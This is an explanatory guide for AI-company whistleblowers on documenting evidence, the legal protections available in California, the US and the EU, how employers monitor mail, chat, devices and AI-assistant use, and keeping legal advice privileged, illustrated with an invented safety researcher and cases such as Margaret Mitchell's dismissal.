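# Digital safety for AI-lab whistleblowers: documenting evidence and communicating securely

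## What a whistleblower at an AI company needs to protect

A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or serious danger inside an organisation to someone able to act on it. At an AI company, that may be a researcher who tests models before release, an engineer who trains them, a contractor who probes them for weaknesses, or a policy employee who happened to see an email about the problem. Most of the public debate concerns the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable models, known as frontier models.

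In 2024 it became public that OpenAI had been making departing employees choose between their vested equity (shares they had already earned) and a promise never to criticise the company, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, and that the company backed down after the press covered the story. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, offered little to someone who feared a danger that no law yet forbade.

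A worker's legal protection depends heavily on whom they tell. They can report to their employer through a manager, an internal hotline or the board. They can report to a public authority, such as a regulator, an attorney general, the police or, in the United States, a member of Congress. They can also tell the public through a journalist, an open letter or an online post, which American law protects least. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) note that international best practice protects public disclosure when the danger is grave or the wrongdoing goes persistently unaddressed, but they call such protection unprecedented in the United States. This slightly overstates the case, since the Supreme Court sided in 2015 with an air marshal who had gone to a reporter. However, he was a federal employee, and the statute that protected him does not cover the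 staff of a private AI company.

### Risks that pull against each other

Careful digital practice addresses three risks. The employer may find out who made the report. The worker may lose evidence when the company closes an account or a log expires, or may have a file that nobody can show is genuine. The company may also sue or dismiss the worker over how they obtained the evidence, regardless of the report's merits.

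A worker can avoid one of these risks and still be harmed by another. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. She had no anonymity to lose, but she would need proof that the firing was retaliation, and Sayidali and colleagues say almost no one can prove that.

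Copying evidence protects against losing it but makes the other two risks worse. Each download may add a line to an access log, which records which account opened, searched, copied or printed which item, and when. It may also breach a confidentiality agreement. Leaving the file where it is avoids both problems but leaves it with the company, which has the most reason to want it gone. Removing the author's name and the dates from a document helps to hide its source, but it also removes some of what a court would use to decide whether the document is real.

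Anonymity can make retaliation harder to prove. A worker who claims retaliation usually has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. Ganz and Koch recommend a test of this kind, under which the employer then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. If the manager never learns or suspects who made the report, there can be no retaliation for it and no claim. The worker is more exposed when the manager guesses who it was and acts on the guess without writing anything down. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to people whom the employer only perceives to be whistleblowers, which would help, but the worker would still have to prove that perception.

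### Metadata, encryption, anonymity and privilege

Metadata is data about a file or message, such as its author, time, place, device or recipient, rather than its content. A photograph can include the camera's serial number and the coordinates where someone took it. A text document often includes its author's name. A message's metadata shows that two people were in touch, which may be the most damaging part. For example, a record of a call to a regulator's hotline the morning after a heated meeting can expose a whistleblower even if nobody recorded the conversation.

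End-to-end encryption protects a message in transit by letting only the sender's and recipient's devices read it, not the service that carries it. It does not protect against someone who picks up the unlocked phone, or against endpoint software, which runs on a computer or phone and reports the device's activity to the employer's security team. It also does not hide the sender's name from the recipient, who may repeat it.

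Anonymity means that a message cannot be linked to the person who sent it. Encryption alone does not provide this, though people often assume it does. *The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI employees, defines privacy as only the intended people seeing the data, and anonymity as being able to act without a persistent identifier. A pseudonym is somewhere between the two, since it is a lasting identity whose owner is unknown. The guide also warns that the facts in a document can point to its source, a risk that no software can remove. If four people attended a meeting, a summary of it has only four possible authors, even with all identifying metadata removed.

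Attorney-client privilege, unlike the other three, is a legal rule. It lets a client refuse to disclose confidential communications with a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice, even to a court. The rule protects the communications but not the underlying facts, so a worker cannot shield a company document from disclosure by giving it to a lawyer. The company's own lawyers represent the company, so an employee cannot claim privilege over a conversation with one of them.

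### A threat model for one researcher

A threat model is a short written answer to what needs protecting, from whom, how it could be exposed and what can be done about it. AIWI frames these as questions about assets, threat actors, vulnerabilities and countermeasures. In an invented example, Mara tests models for safety at an AI company in California. Her team ran a hundred trials to see whether a new model would give a novice real help towards a biological weapon. She remembers that it did so in 31 trials, but the company gave the number as 13 in its published safety report.

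Mara first needs to protect the original result and some way of showing that it is the original. She also needs to protect her name (for now at least), her job, and the large part of her pay that comes in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If Mara is not an American citizen, her right to stay in the country may also depend on her job. She should also protect the colleagues who ran the trials with her, and the trial transcripts, which could do real harm if they leaked.

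She mostly has to worry about people close by: the manager who signed off the report, the security staff who can search the access logs, the company's lawyers, and colleagues who might guess. She also has to worry about a careless recipient. A foreign intelligence service might well want the transcripts, but it has no interest in whether 31 became 13, so a plan built around spies would misdirect her effort.

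She could be exposed in mundane ways. Perhaps only six people ever saw the raw result. If she opens the file tonight for the first time in two months, and a regulator writes to the company next week, the company can use its access log to pick her out of the six. If she emails the file to herself, she gives the company a complaint about her conduct that it can pursue without ever discussing the number. If she does nothing and the company suspends her on Friday, she loses access to her account and has only her memory of the evidence.

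Her countermeasures depend on those answers, and the first ones are modest. She can stop looking things up that her work does not require. Before she copies anything, she can consult her own lawyer, using a device and account the company does not control. She can tell the lawyer where the record is and who else has seen it, so that an investigator with legal powers could demand it. She should also consider whether the 13 might be a mistyped 31. An innocent mistake would change what she should do first, and she might be able to find out by asking a question in the ordinary course of her work. She should revise her threat model as her situation changes. Once she has put her name to an internal complaint, for example, she no longer needs to hide her identity from her manager, but she should start keeping a record of how he treats her.

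AIWI says of its toolkit that no collection of tools can guarantee safety, and neither can any other precaution Mara takes. She can make some bad outcomes less likely and choose which of the remaining ones she would rather face.

### Which disclosures the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation because of its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. California's rules matter most, since most frontier AI developers are headquartered there. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against workers who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or within the company. It also forbids company policies that would prevent such reports. LawAI explains that the section does not cover reports of dangers that break no law. In its example, which is close to Mara's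 case, tests show that a model can give extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon, the company releases it anyway, and an employee tells the government. Section 1102.5 would not protect that employee unless the release broke some rule. Illinois offers better protection in such cases, with a statute that covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety.

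California's SB 53, passed in 2025, fills part of the gap. It protects reports about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of the ways the statute lists. LawAI pointed out that a similar list in an earlier draft would have left out a model that was especially capable with conventional explosives. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments had also narrowed who qualifies. The final section covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Mara is one of them, but the engineer at the next desk may not be. The engineer may still have some protection, because SB 53 separately forbids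 frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the published 13 is such a statement, it breaks a state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. The statute excuses statements made in good faith, so whether the 13 breaks the law is a question for Mara's lawyer.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, which member states implement through their own laws, protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to infringements of that Act. According to Ganz and Koch, the Directive allows seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to provide substantive feedback. They think deadlines matter because the belief that nothing will happen is what most deters people from reporting. As in California, the protection has a limit. Article 87 covers only infringements, so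 someone who reports a danger that the Act does not regulate needs another legal basis for protection.

No U.S. federal statute yet protects whistleblowers at private AI companies as a class. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The second is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill would cover reports to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to investigate, but it does not list journalists. A worker who won a claim would get the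 job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Workers could not waive these rights by contract. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the office of Senator Chris Coons, a sponsor, blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging reports to the government.

The bill forbids retaliation "because of any lawful act done by the covered individual", so a worker who broke the law to get the evidence may lose this protection. It also protects reports of a *failure to appropriately respond* to a danger, which is narrower than protecting reports of the danger itself. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from AIWI and the think tank CARMA (Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment), would delete the words about failure to respond because they may double what the worker has to prove and give employers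 a ready-made defence. It also proposes covering reports of breaches of state law, because California, New York, Colorado and Illinois are regulating AI faster than the federal government. The objection to the wording seems sound, since Mara could show that the number was wrong long before she could show what her superiors had failed to do about it.

The bill has not become law on its own. *The Future of AI Regulation* (Smulison, National Whistleblower Center) lists both the Senate and House versions as pending. Its best chance came in June 2026, when Senators Grassley and Coons filed nearly identical wording as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of that bill on 8 December, saying it was based on the version the committee reported on 16 June and the one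 the House passed on 22 July. The announcement does not mention whistleblowers, and a separately filed amendment would be in neither version unless someone had added it. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, the last headed "Other Matters", so the whistleblower wording could be in many places. Whether it survived is unconfirmed. Until a lawyer can point to the section in an enacted statute, an AI worker should plan as if there were no such federal protection.

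### Thirty earlier cases

Of the research done with AI in mind, *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) comes closest to showing how often whistleblowing goes badly. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

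Employers retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases, where the lower figure assumes that none of the unclear cases involved retaliation and the higher assumes that all did. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57% of the whistleblowers, and four of the thirty received death threats. Only 13% reported anonymously. Half made their first report inside the organisation and half outside it, but over 80% had gone outside by their last report. A worker who plans to start with a manager should therefore consider beforehand what a later report to a regulator would require.

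These percentages don't predict what will happen to Mara, because Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. This bias affects the anonymity figure most, since people who stay anonymous are unlikely to become well known, and Beri and Baker attribute the 13% to it. The sample is also small. Even a random sample of thirty would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either side of a figure near 60%. The shift from internal to external recipients is better supported, because an earlier study without the bias towards famous whistleblowers found the same pattern. Retaliation was common among people whose stories became known, which is reason enough to prepare for it.

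### Why AI companies watch their staff

Preventing theft gives an AI company a better reason to monitor its employees than catching people like Mara does. An enormously expensive training run produces a set of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it. The training methods are valuable too, and some can fit in a short document or be memorized. LawAI considers what would happen if the law protected every disclosure an employee chose to make about a frontier model. A rival could obtain weights and algorithmic secrets by hiring one person with access to them. Companies would then have less reason to invest in research. Worse, publishing details about a dangerous capability could help a criminal or a hostile state reproduce it.

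American law is meant to protect both interests by taking into account who receives a secret and why it is disclosed. Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges. But since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who discloses one in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. On LawAI's reading, this again leaves out workers who report a grave danger that breaks no law. LawAI suggests that a designated government office, equipped to handle sensitive material, would ease some of the companies' worries. Companies would have little reason to object to a disclosure made only to people with a duty to keep it secret.

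Weak security can itself be worth reporting, and the proposed federal Act would protect an employee who reported it. But a whistleblower can be hard to distinguish from a thief. Both may open and copy files outside their usual work, late in the evening, and the access log records the same events for each without showing why. A security team that questions Mara about a download may be doing what the public would want, but a manager who wants to be rid of her may also use the download as an excuse. She can make herself easier to distinguish from a thief by opening and copying as little as possible. Her complaint concerns one number in one report, so she does not need the model's weights, its source code or the transcripts of the trials, and she would find it very hard to explain having any of them.

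## What an employer can see on its devices, accounts and networks

People who use a work-issued machine should expect some kind of monitoring, according to Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows* (2026). Software makers publish manuals for administrators, so Mara can look up what Slack or Google would let her company read. But the manuals don't show which features her company has switched on, or whether anyone looks at the results. To learn more about that, she can check her employment contract, the company's security policy and whatever journalists and lawsuits have revealed. *Security*, Matt Mitchell's guide for technology workers, notes that contracts often cover the data around a person's work as well as the work itself, including phone logs and what they printed, where and when.

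### Mail, chat and documents

Suppose Mara's company uses Slack for chat and Google Workspace for mail and documents. Her direct messages on Slack are private from her colleagues but not from the company. On the Business+ and Enterprise plans, workspace owners can apply for a tool that exports every conversation, including private channels and direct messages, as far as the law permits. Enterprise owners can also export a single person's conversations. Owners on cheaper plans must apply to Slack for each export and show legal process, the members' consent or a legal right to the data. Exports that cover private conversations also include those with Slackbot, the built-in helper, according to Slack's *Export your workspace data*.

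Enterprise owners can also connect outside programs that archive messages or scan them for sensitive data, so a copy of Mara's messages may exist outside Slack before anyone thinks of investigating her. If she writes to a friend at another company through a shared channel, both companies may have the conversation. Each company decides how long Slack keeps its messages, and paid workspaces keep them indefinitely by default.

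Google's equivalent is Vault, which lets authorised administrators search and export what staff keep in Workspace. The company can set a retention rule, which fixes how long Vault keeps each kind of item, or a hold, which preserves particular people's data even if they delete it. Companies typically use holds when they expect a lawsuit. Since November 2025, Google has let companies require extra approval before an administrator can export anything. Mara's manager would normally have to ask someone else to run the search, but the software doesn't prevent that person from agreeing.

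Vault also covers some drafts and messages that people assume are gone. Google's *Supported services & data types* explains that Gmail saves a new version of a draft whenever the writer pauses for a few seconds. Administrators can search the earlier versions for about a day, or for up to 30 days if the writer used certain outside mail programs. They can search a discarded draft for 30 days, so if Mara types a letter to a regulator in her work account and then deletes it, the company can still read it during that time. Gmail's "confidential mode" lets her set an expiry date on a message, but her company can still read the message after it expires.

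Vault doesn't cover Google Chat messages sent with history off, though an administrator can prevent staff from turning history off. If someone outside the company sends Mara a confidential-mode email, Vault shows the subject and header but not the text.

Access logs, which are separate from Vault, record which files Mara opens. Google keeps its log of document activity for six months and Microsoft keeps its standard audit log for 180 days, but a company can copy either log into its own systems and keep it for years. Microsoft's log can also include the search terms a person enters in mail or shared files. A log entry can show that Mara's account opened the trial results at 9.14 on a Tuesday, but not whether she read them.

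### The laptop, the printer and the USB port

Software on a work device can record activity that never passes through a work account. Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management, for example, collects signs that an employee may be leaking or stealing data. On laptops that a company has enrolled, it can detect when someone copies files to a USB drive or a personal cloud account, or views, copies, shares or prints files in the Edge and Chrome browsers. A Microsoft notice also describes alerts for employees who send attachments to a free mail service or to themselves.

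Tech Worker Handbook's *When It's Time to Take a Stand*, a practitioners' guide, warns that laptops log every external drive plugged into them, and that printers record the names of documents, who printed them and when. Even if a printer's log doesn't include a document's contents, a title such as "bio-uplift raw results" can reveal what was printed.

Vault cannot open Mara's private Gmail account, but if she reads that account on her work laptop, screenshot software can capture her emails and keystroke-recording software can capture her password. These tools can also capture what she reads and types in an encrypted messaging app on the laptop.

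The security team usually reads this data, but outside companies may receive it too. ABC News cites an investigation by three universities which found that some of the most common monitoring programs had shared workers' names, email addresses and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies, without clearly disclosing it. How long the data is kept depends on the monitoring product and the employer's contract, and staff rarely see the product or the contract.

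### Three kinds of phone

Employers can often see less on a personal phone, and more on a laptop, than people expect. Companies control phones through device management, which is built into iPhones and Android phones and lets an administrator install apps and enforce settings. Apple's *Managing Devices and Corporate Data* (2022) states that this system can never reach personal email, messages or browser history, whoever owns the phone. On a personal iPhone, the administrator can see which work apps are installed and delete work data, but cannot list personal apps, locate the phone or erase the whole device.

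Those last limits depend on how the phone joined the system. Apple designed User Enrollment for phones that employees own, and it lets administrators manage only the organisation's accounts and settings. Other methods give the company more control, and it can use some of them on personal phones too. Mara can check the phone's settings, which list what the company manages.

Android can keep work apps and their data in a work profile, a separate area of the phone whose apps have a small briefcase badge. According to Bayton, a reference site on Android management, the employer cannot see personal apps, photos, messages, call logs or browsing outside that profile. It generally cannot see the phone's location either, unless a work app needs it and the owner has agreed. The employer can remotely delete the work profile and everything in it, so a whistleblower who keeps notes in a work app may lose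 them if suspended.

A company-owned Android phone can have a work profile too. According to Google's *Enhancing work profile privacy on company-owned devices*, the administrator can restrict what the employee does on the personal side without seeing how they use it. Some companies issue phones with no personal side, and the administrator controls everything on those. The company can ask for either kind of phone back, whatever its settings.

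| | Company-owned phone | Personal phone with a work profile or managed work account | Personal phone with no work account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work mail, chat and files | Visible through the work accounts | Visible through the work accounts | None on the phone |
| List of apps | Often all of them | Usually work apps only | Not visible |
| Personal messages and browsing history | Not through Apple's system or outside an Android work profile | Not through device management | Not visible |
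| Internet traffic | Possibly all of it | Possibly traffic from work apps | Only on the office network |
| Remote deletion | Usually the whole phone | Usually work data only | None |

The makers' assurances cover only device management. Jamf's *Data privacy and security on BYOD devices*, from a company that sells management software for Apple devices, notes that work apps on a personal phone may send their traffic through the employer's network. According to 9to5Mac, a company can also force a device to connect through its own network, where it can monitor the traffic, and can install more invasive tools on a Mac. Even without device management, signing in to Slack gives the company a record of the phone's type and internet address. The last column of the table is the only option that keeps the employer's software out of a conversation with a lawyer.

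### Networks, doors and meetings

An office network can log which device contacted which service, when, and how much data it sent. Most websites encrypt their pages, so the log would ordinarily show that Mara's own phone had contacted a regulator's website but not what she typed there. On a company laptop, the employer can install a certificate that lets its security equipment decrypt the traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. If she uses her own phone's mobile connection instead, the office network won't record that traffic.

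Door badge records show which card opened which door and when, but not who was carrying the card or what that person did inside. Companies can import these records into Microsoft Purview, which can show an attempt to enter a restricted server room, for example, alongside the same person's downloads. Microsoft also mentions unusual working hours as a possible sign of risk.

Meetings leave more records than they used to. Google says Vault covers recordings of video meetings, along with their chat, questions and polls. A remark that Mara types to the group during a recorded meeting can end up in the same archive as the recording. Automatic note-takers produce a searchable transcript, which may go to everyone invited, including people who didn't attend. Even if nobody recorded the meeting, the calendar shows who was invited.

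No general rule sets how long a company must keep network logs, badge records or recordings. Some companies delete them after weeks and others keep them for years. Long retention can hurt Mara, but it can also help her, since a meeting transcript may be the best proof that she pointed out the wrong number.

### The company's AI assistants

Conversations with an AI assistant are unusually revealing because people explain their worries to it. If Mara asks the company's chatbot whether California law protects someone who reports a false safety figure, she creates a dated record of her suspicion, in her own words, before she has told anyone.

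Administrators have been able to search staff conversations with Google's Gemini app through Vault since February 2025, and to apply retention rules and litigation holds to them since June 2026. Tax Heal's *Google Vault now supports retention rules and litigation holds for Gemini app*, a repost of Google's announcement, explains that under a hold, a conversation the employee deletes disappears from the employee's view but stays visible to administrators. Vault does not cover images and other media attached to prompts, or the Gemini features inside Gmail and Docs. Microsoft's indicators can analyse prompts and answers in its own Copilot assistants and in other companies' AI applications, including ones that its software finds through employees' browsing.

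*Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats* (Wilkins, 2026) describes Smart Reports, a tool Anthropic launched in late 2026 that summarises for managers how a team uses the company's Claude assistant and what work the team gets done. Anthropic says the tool anonymises the sessions. Wilkins is sceptical, because researchers had easily identified people in an earlier set of data that Anthropic had anonymised. In a team of six, questions about whistleblower law mentioned in a summary would be easy to trace to the person who asked them. The tool is for Anthropic's customers, so its existence is not evidence of how Anthropic monitors its own staff.

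An AI company that runs its own model for its employees can also access their chats with it more easily, because the prompts arrive on the company's own servers and it doesn't have to ask a supplier for them.

### How an alert on unusual behaviour works

No security team can read everything, so software flags unusual activity. In Purview, all the indicators are off by default, and the company chooses which to turn on. The software starts scoring a person only after a triggering event, such as a serious data-loss alert or a leaving date sent from the personnel system. Microsoft's ready-made policy for departing employees looks for downloads, printing and copies to personal cloud storage around the time they resign. Texas A&M's guide to the same product, *Insider Risk Management*, also lists performance improvement plans among the personnel events that companies can feed in. If Mara's manager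 puts her on such a plan after she complains, the software could monitor her more closely even if the manager never asks the security team to do so.

Once the monitoring covers a person, the software counts what they do. In Microsoft's example, an administrator sets three daily levels for activity in shared files. Ten events raise the risk score a little, 20 raise it more and 30 raise it a lot. Instead of using fixed numbers, the company can compare the person's activity with their usual activity for that day. Suppose Mara normally downloads four files on a Tuesday and this Tuesday downloads 40. Texas A&M gives activity at ten times a person's baseline as an example of what would start an investigation.

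Purview can also take job role into account by comparing the total amount a person appears to have moved out of the company over the last 30 days with the norm for their peers. It identifies peers by job title, reporting structure and access to the same shared files. A volume of customer email that is normal for a salesperson could therefore look alarming from a safety tester. The company can also raise the scores of employees who are on a priority list or who handle more sensitive material than others do. Many safety researchers would be in the second group.

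Purview replaces people's names with pseudonyms by default, so the analyst who first sees an alert may not know whose it is. Companies can turn this off. When an administrator adds someone manually, the software can show that person's activity for the previous 90 days, so an administrator who adds Mara today may see what she did in September.

Microsoft also offers to scan messages for what it calls employment stressors, which include bullying, violent threats, "failure to take criticism" and an inability to work with a team. The classifiers could plausibly mistake repeated written objections to a safety figure for one of the last two. Microsoft's documentation gives no error rates for them, so it's hard to know how often this would happen.

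Even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people when theft is rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, five of whom are stealing secrets. If the software flags four of the five and only 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 54 people, about 50 of whom have stolen nothing. An alert is therefore a poor reason to dismiss Mara, though it does justify asking her a question.

The opposite mistake is to assume that access is safe because it prompts no response. Viewing the raw result once is unlikely to trigger an alert, but it still leaves a log entry that the company can search for after a leak.

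### Margaret Mitchell's mailbox

Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, whom Google forced out in late 2020. Tech Worker Handbook's *Documenting Evidence* quotes *Wired* magazine's account of what followed. Sources inside Google told the magazine that Mitchell wrote a script to search her work Gmail account and retrieve her notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. On 20 January 2021 Google suspended her, saying she had triggered an internal security system. It fired her on 19 February, citing several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents".

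Google told the news site Axios in January that its systems had detected an account moving thousands of files and sharing them with several external accounts. Both versions can be true, because a script that collects notes from a mailbox could easily collect a lot of other material too. Google has not published the list of files or the rule that triggered the alert, and the public record doesn't show how much of the material was evidence of discrimination and how much was confidential business information.

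She had every right to read that mailbox, but the security system still treated her bulk collection of its messages as a threat, and the same could happen to someone like Mara. The speed and volume of the collection probably mattered and, according to Google, so did the destination. A script that fetches thousands of emails looks much less like ordinary work than a person reading ten old ones in an afternoon. The bulk collection also gave Google a reason to dismiss her that had nothing to do with her criticism of the company.

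### What Meta and xAI have done

The best-documented recent case of monitoring at an AI company is Meta's. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that in April 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' work computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots. Meta wanted the data to teach its AI models how people use computers. According to RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, the software tracked staff activity on hundreds of websites, including Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub, and staff could not opt out. Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'* reports that Meta responded to the backlash by saying it had monitored activity on company machines in some form for years.

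More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried it would capture passwords, credit card details and immigration documents. In June Meta let employees pause the tracking for half an hour at a time, and *'We have heard your concerns'* (Hale, 2026) reported that they could also ask for a permanent exemption. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. Meta had paused the programme by 22 June, and it was still suspended two months later. Meta said taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but the company has not explained what it did with the data already collected.

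Nothing in these reports suggests that Meta used the programme to look for whistleblowers. It is still a warning to them, because a company can use data it collected for one purpose for another, and because Meta turned out not to control who could read the data. If a worker drafted a complaint on a Meta laptop that spring, coworkers outside the security team could perhaps have read it for a time.

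*Business Insider* reported in July 2025 that xAI had told the tutors who help train its chatbot, Grok, to install Hubstaff, a program that tracks working time and the websites and apps people use. Some of the tutors were working on their own laptops. A personal computer with an employer's software on it is no longer private for documenting evidence or communicating securely.

### Consent and notice in the United States

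American law does little to stop a private employer from watching its own systems. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally forbids intercepting other people's communications, but makes an exception where one party consents. Employers get that consent through policies that staff accept when they join or log in. The Act also lets the provider of a communications service look at messages it stores, and courts have generally allowed employers to rely on this for their own email systems. An employer that used a worker's saved password to get into a private account would have a much weaker legal defense.

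A few states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. New York's law, in force since May 2022, requires private employers who monitor email, internet use or phone calls to give new staff written notice, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where all staff can see it. The fine is $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third or later one, a negligible sum for a frontier AI company. Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws. All three laws do little to limit what an employer may monitor once it has given notice.

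California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. Since 2023, its consumer privacy law has also required larger businesses to tell employees what kinds of personal information they collect and to give them a copy on request. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarises four laws on workplace technology that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. One of them, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information. Mara's employer therefore could not dismiss her on the basis of a Purview alert alone, but an investigator who wanted to confirm the alert might easily do so.

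AB 1883, another of the four, bans AI surveillance tools that infer a worker's emotional state or collect data from the nervous system. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm, notes that the bill defined such tools broadly, so the ban might reach software that looks for emotional outbursts in staff messages. An earlier draft, described in the California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) analysis from May, would have helped whistleblowers more directly by stopping employers from using surveillance tools to infer that workers were engaging in legally protected activity. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026), which summarises the signed law, mentions only the bans on emotional and neural data, so the broader ban may not have survived.

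Campaigners do not think this is enough. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report by a coalition of research and labour organisations, which interviewed 25 Californian workers and called for a right to know when and how employers use monitoring software. The existing privacy law gives workers part of that right, but Mara could not tell from a notice that the company collects "internet activity" whether anyone takes screenshots of her laptop.

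### Proportionality in Europe

Under European law, the legality of monitoring depends on whether it was justified, as well as whether the worker knew about it. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, then confronted him with 45 pages of them, including intimate ones to his fiancée. It dismissed him for using company equipment for personal purposes.

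In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect an employee's right to respect for private life. His employer had forbidden personal use of company resources, and he knew it. But the Romanian courts had not established whether the employer had warned him that it might read the content of his messages, or whether it could have achieved its aim less intrusively. The Grand Chamber told national courts to examine both questions, along with the employer's reasons, the extent of the monitoring, the consequences for the worker and the safeguards against abuse. An employer needs a stronger justification to read the content of messages than to record that someone sent them.

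The ruling does not forbid secret surveillance. In 2019 the same court accepted that a Spanish supermarket could film its cashiers with hidden cameras, because the supermarket reasonably suspected serious theft and the filming was limited. An AI company with good grounds to suspect someone of stealing model weights could make a similar argument, and probably a stronger one. Reading a year of an employee's messages because she had disagreed with a published number would be harder to justify.

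The European Convention on Human Rights, which the court applies, also binds the United Kingdom. In both Britain and the EU, data protection law requires employers to have a lawful basis for monitoring. An employee's consent rarely provides one, because few people feel free to refuse their boss. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

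Data protection law also entitles workers to a copy of the personal data their employer has about them, with some exceptions. A European colleague of Mara's could use such a request to get monitoring records that she wouldn't find in any manual. The company would also learn that she was wondering what it had on her, so she would do well to ask a lawyer before sending the request.

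## Getting legal and support help while keeping it confidential

An AI worker should talk to a lawyer before collecting any evidence. Without advice, the worker would have to guess which documents matter and would probably open too many, and the access logs would record each one. A lawyer might explain that a regulator only needs to know where a record is kept, in which case the worker never has to copy it.

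Having a lawyer from the start also makes it easier to keep some options open. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what American companies tell investors, accepts anonymous tips submitted through a lawyer, according to *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide from the AI policy group Encode. If Mara sends a tip under her own name, hiring a lawyer afterwards won't make that tip anonymous.

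AIWI advises insiders to get legal advice before they raise a concern, even internally. Of the six named insiders at AI and other big technology companies whose cases it has documented, only three are known to have had legal support, though AIWI thinks more of them probably had it. If Mara complains in writing that the company misled the public, whether the law protects her may depend on how she words the complaint and who receives it. Legal advice would be excessive if she only wanted to ask a colleague whether the 13 was a typo.

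### What makes a conversation with a lawyer privileged

Courts interpret attorney-client privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them. Rakoff (2026) restated the federal test in *United States v. Heppner*, a ruling on a defendant's conversations with a chatbot. A communication is privileged only if it was between a client and a lawyer, they intended it to be confidential and kept it confidential, and its purpose was to get or give legal advice.

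Attorney-client privilege generally covers a whistleblower's consultation with a lawyer she is thinking of hiring, even if she never does. It doesn't cover a chat with a friend who has a law degree but isn't acting as her lawyer.

Most people who lose attorney-client privilege do so by sharing confidential communications with someone else. A whistleblower could lose it by bringing a sympathetic colleague to the meeting or forwarding the lawyer's email to her sister. Including an interpreter or a paralegal doesn't break privilege, because the lawyer needs their help. Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, point out that privilege already covers many confidential exchanges with people who aren't lawyers, provided they are necessary for the lawyer's work. Two colleagues can also hire the same lawyer, but if they later sue each other, neither can usually keep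 those conversations from the other.

Confidentiality also depends on the purpose of the communication. If Mara gives her lawyer a statement to pass on to a regulator, the statement isn't confidential, because she meant someone else to read it. A court also won't protect a conversation in which a client seeks help with a crime or fraud, such as destroying evidence.

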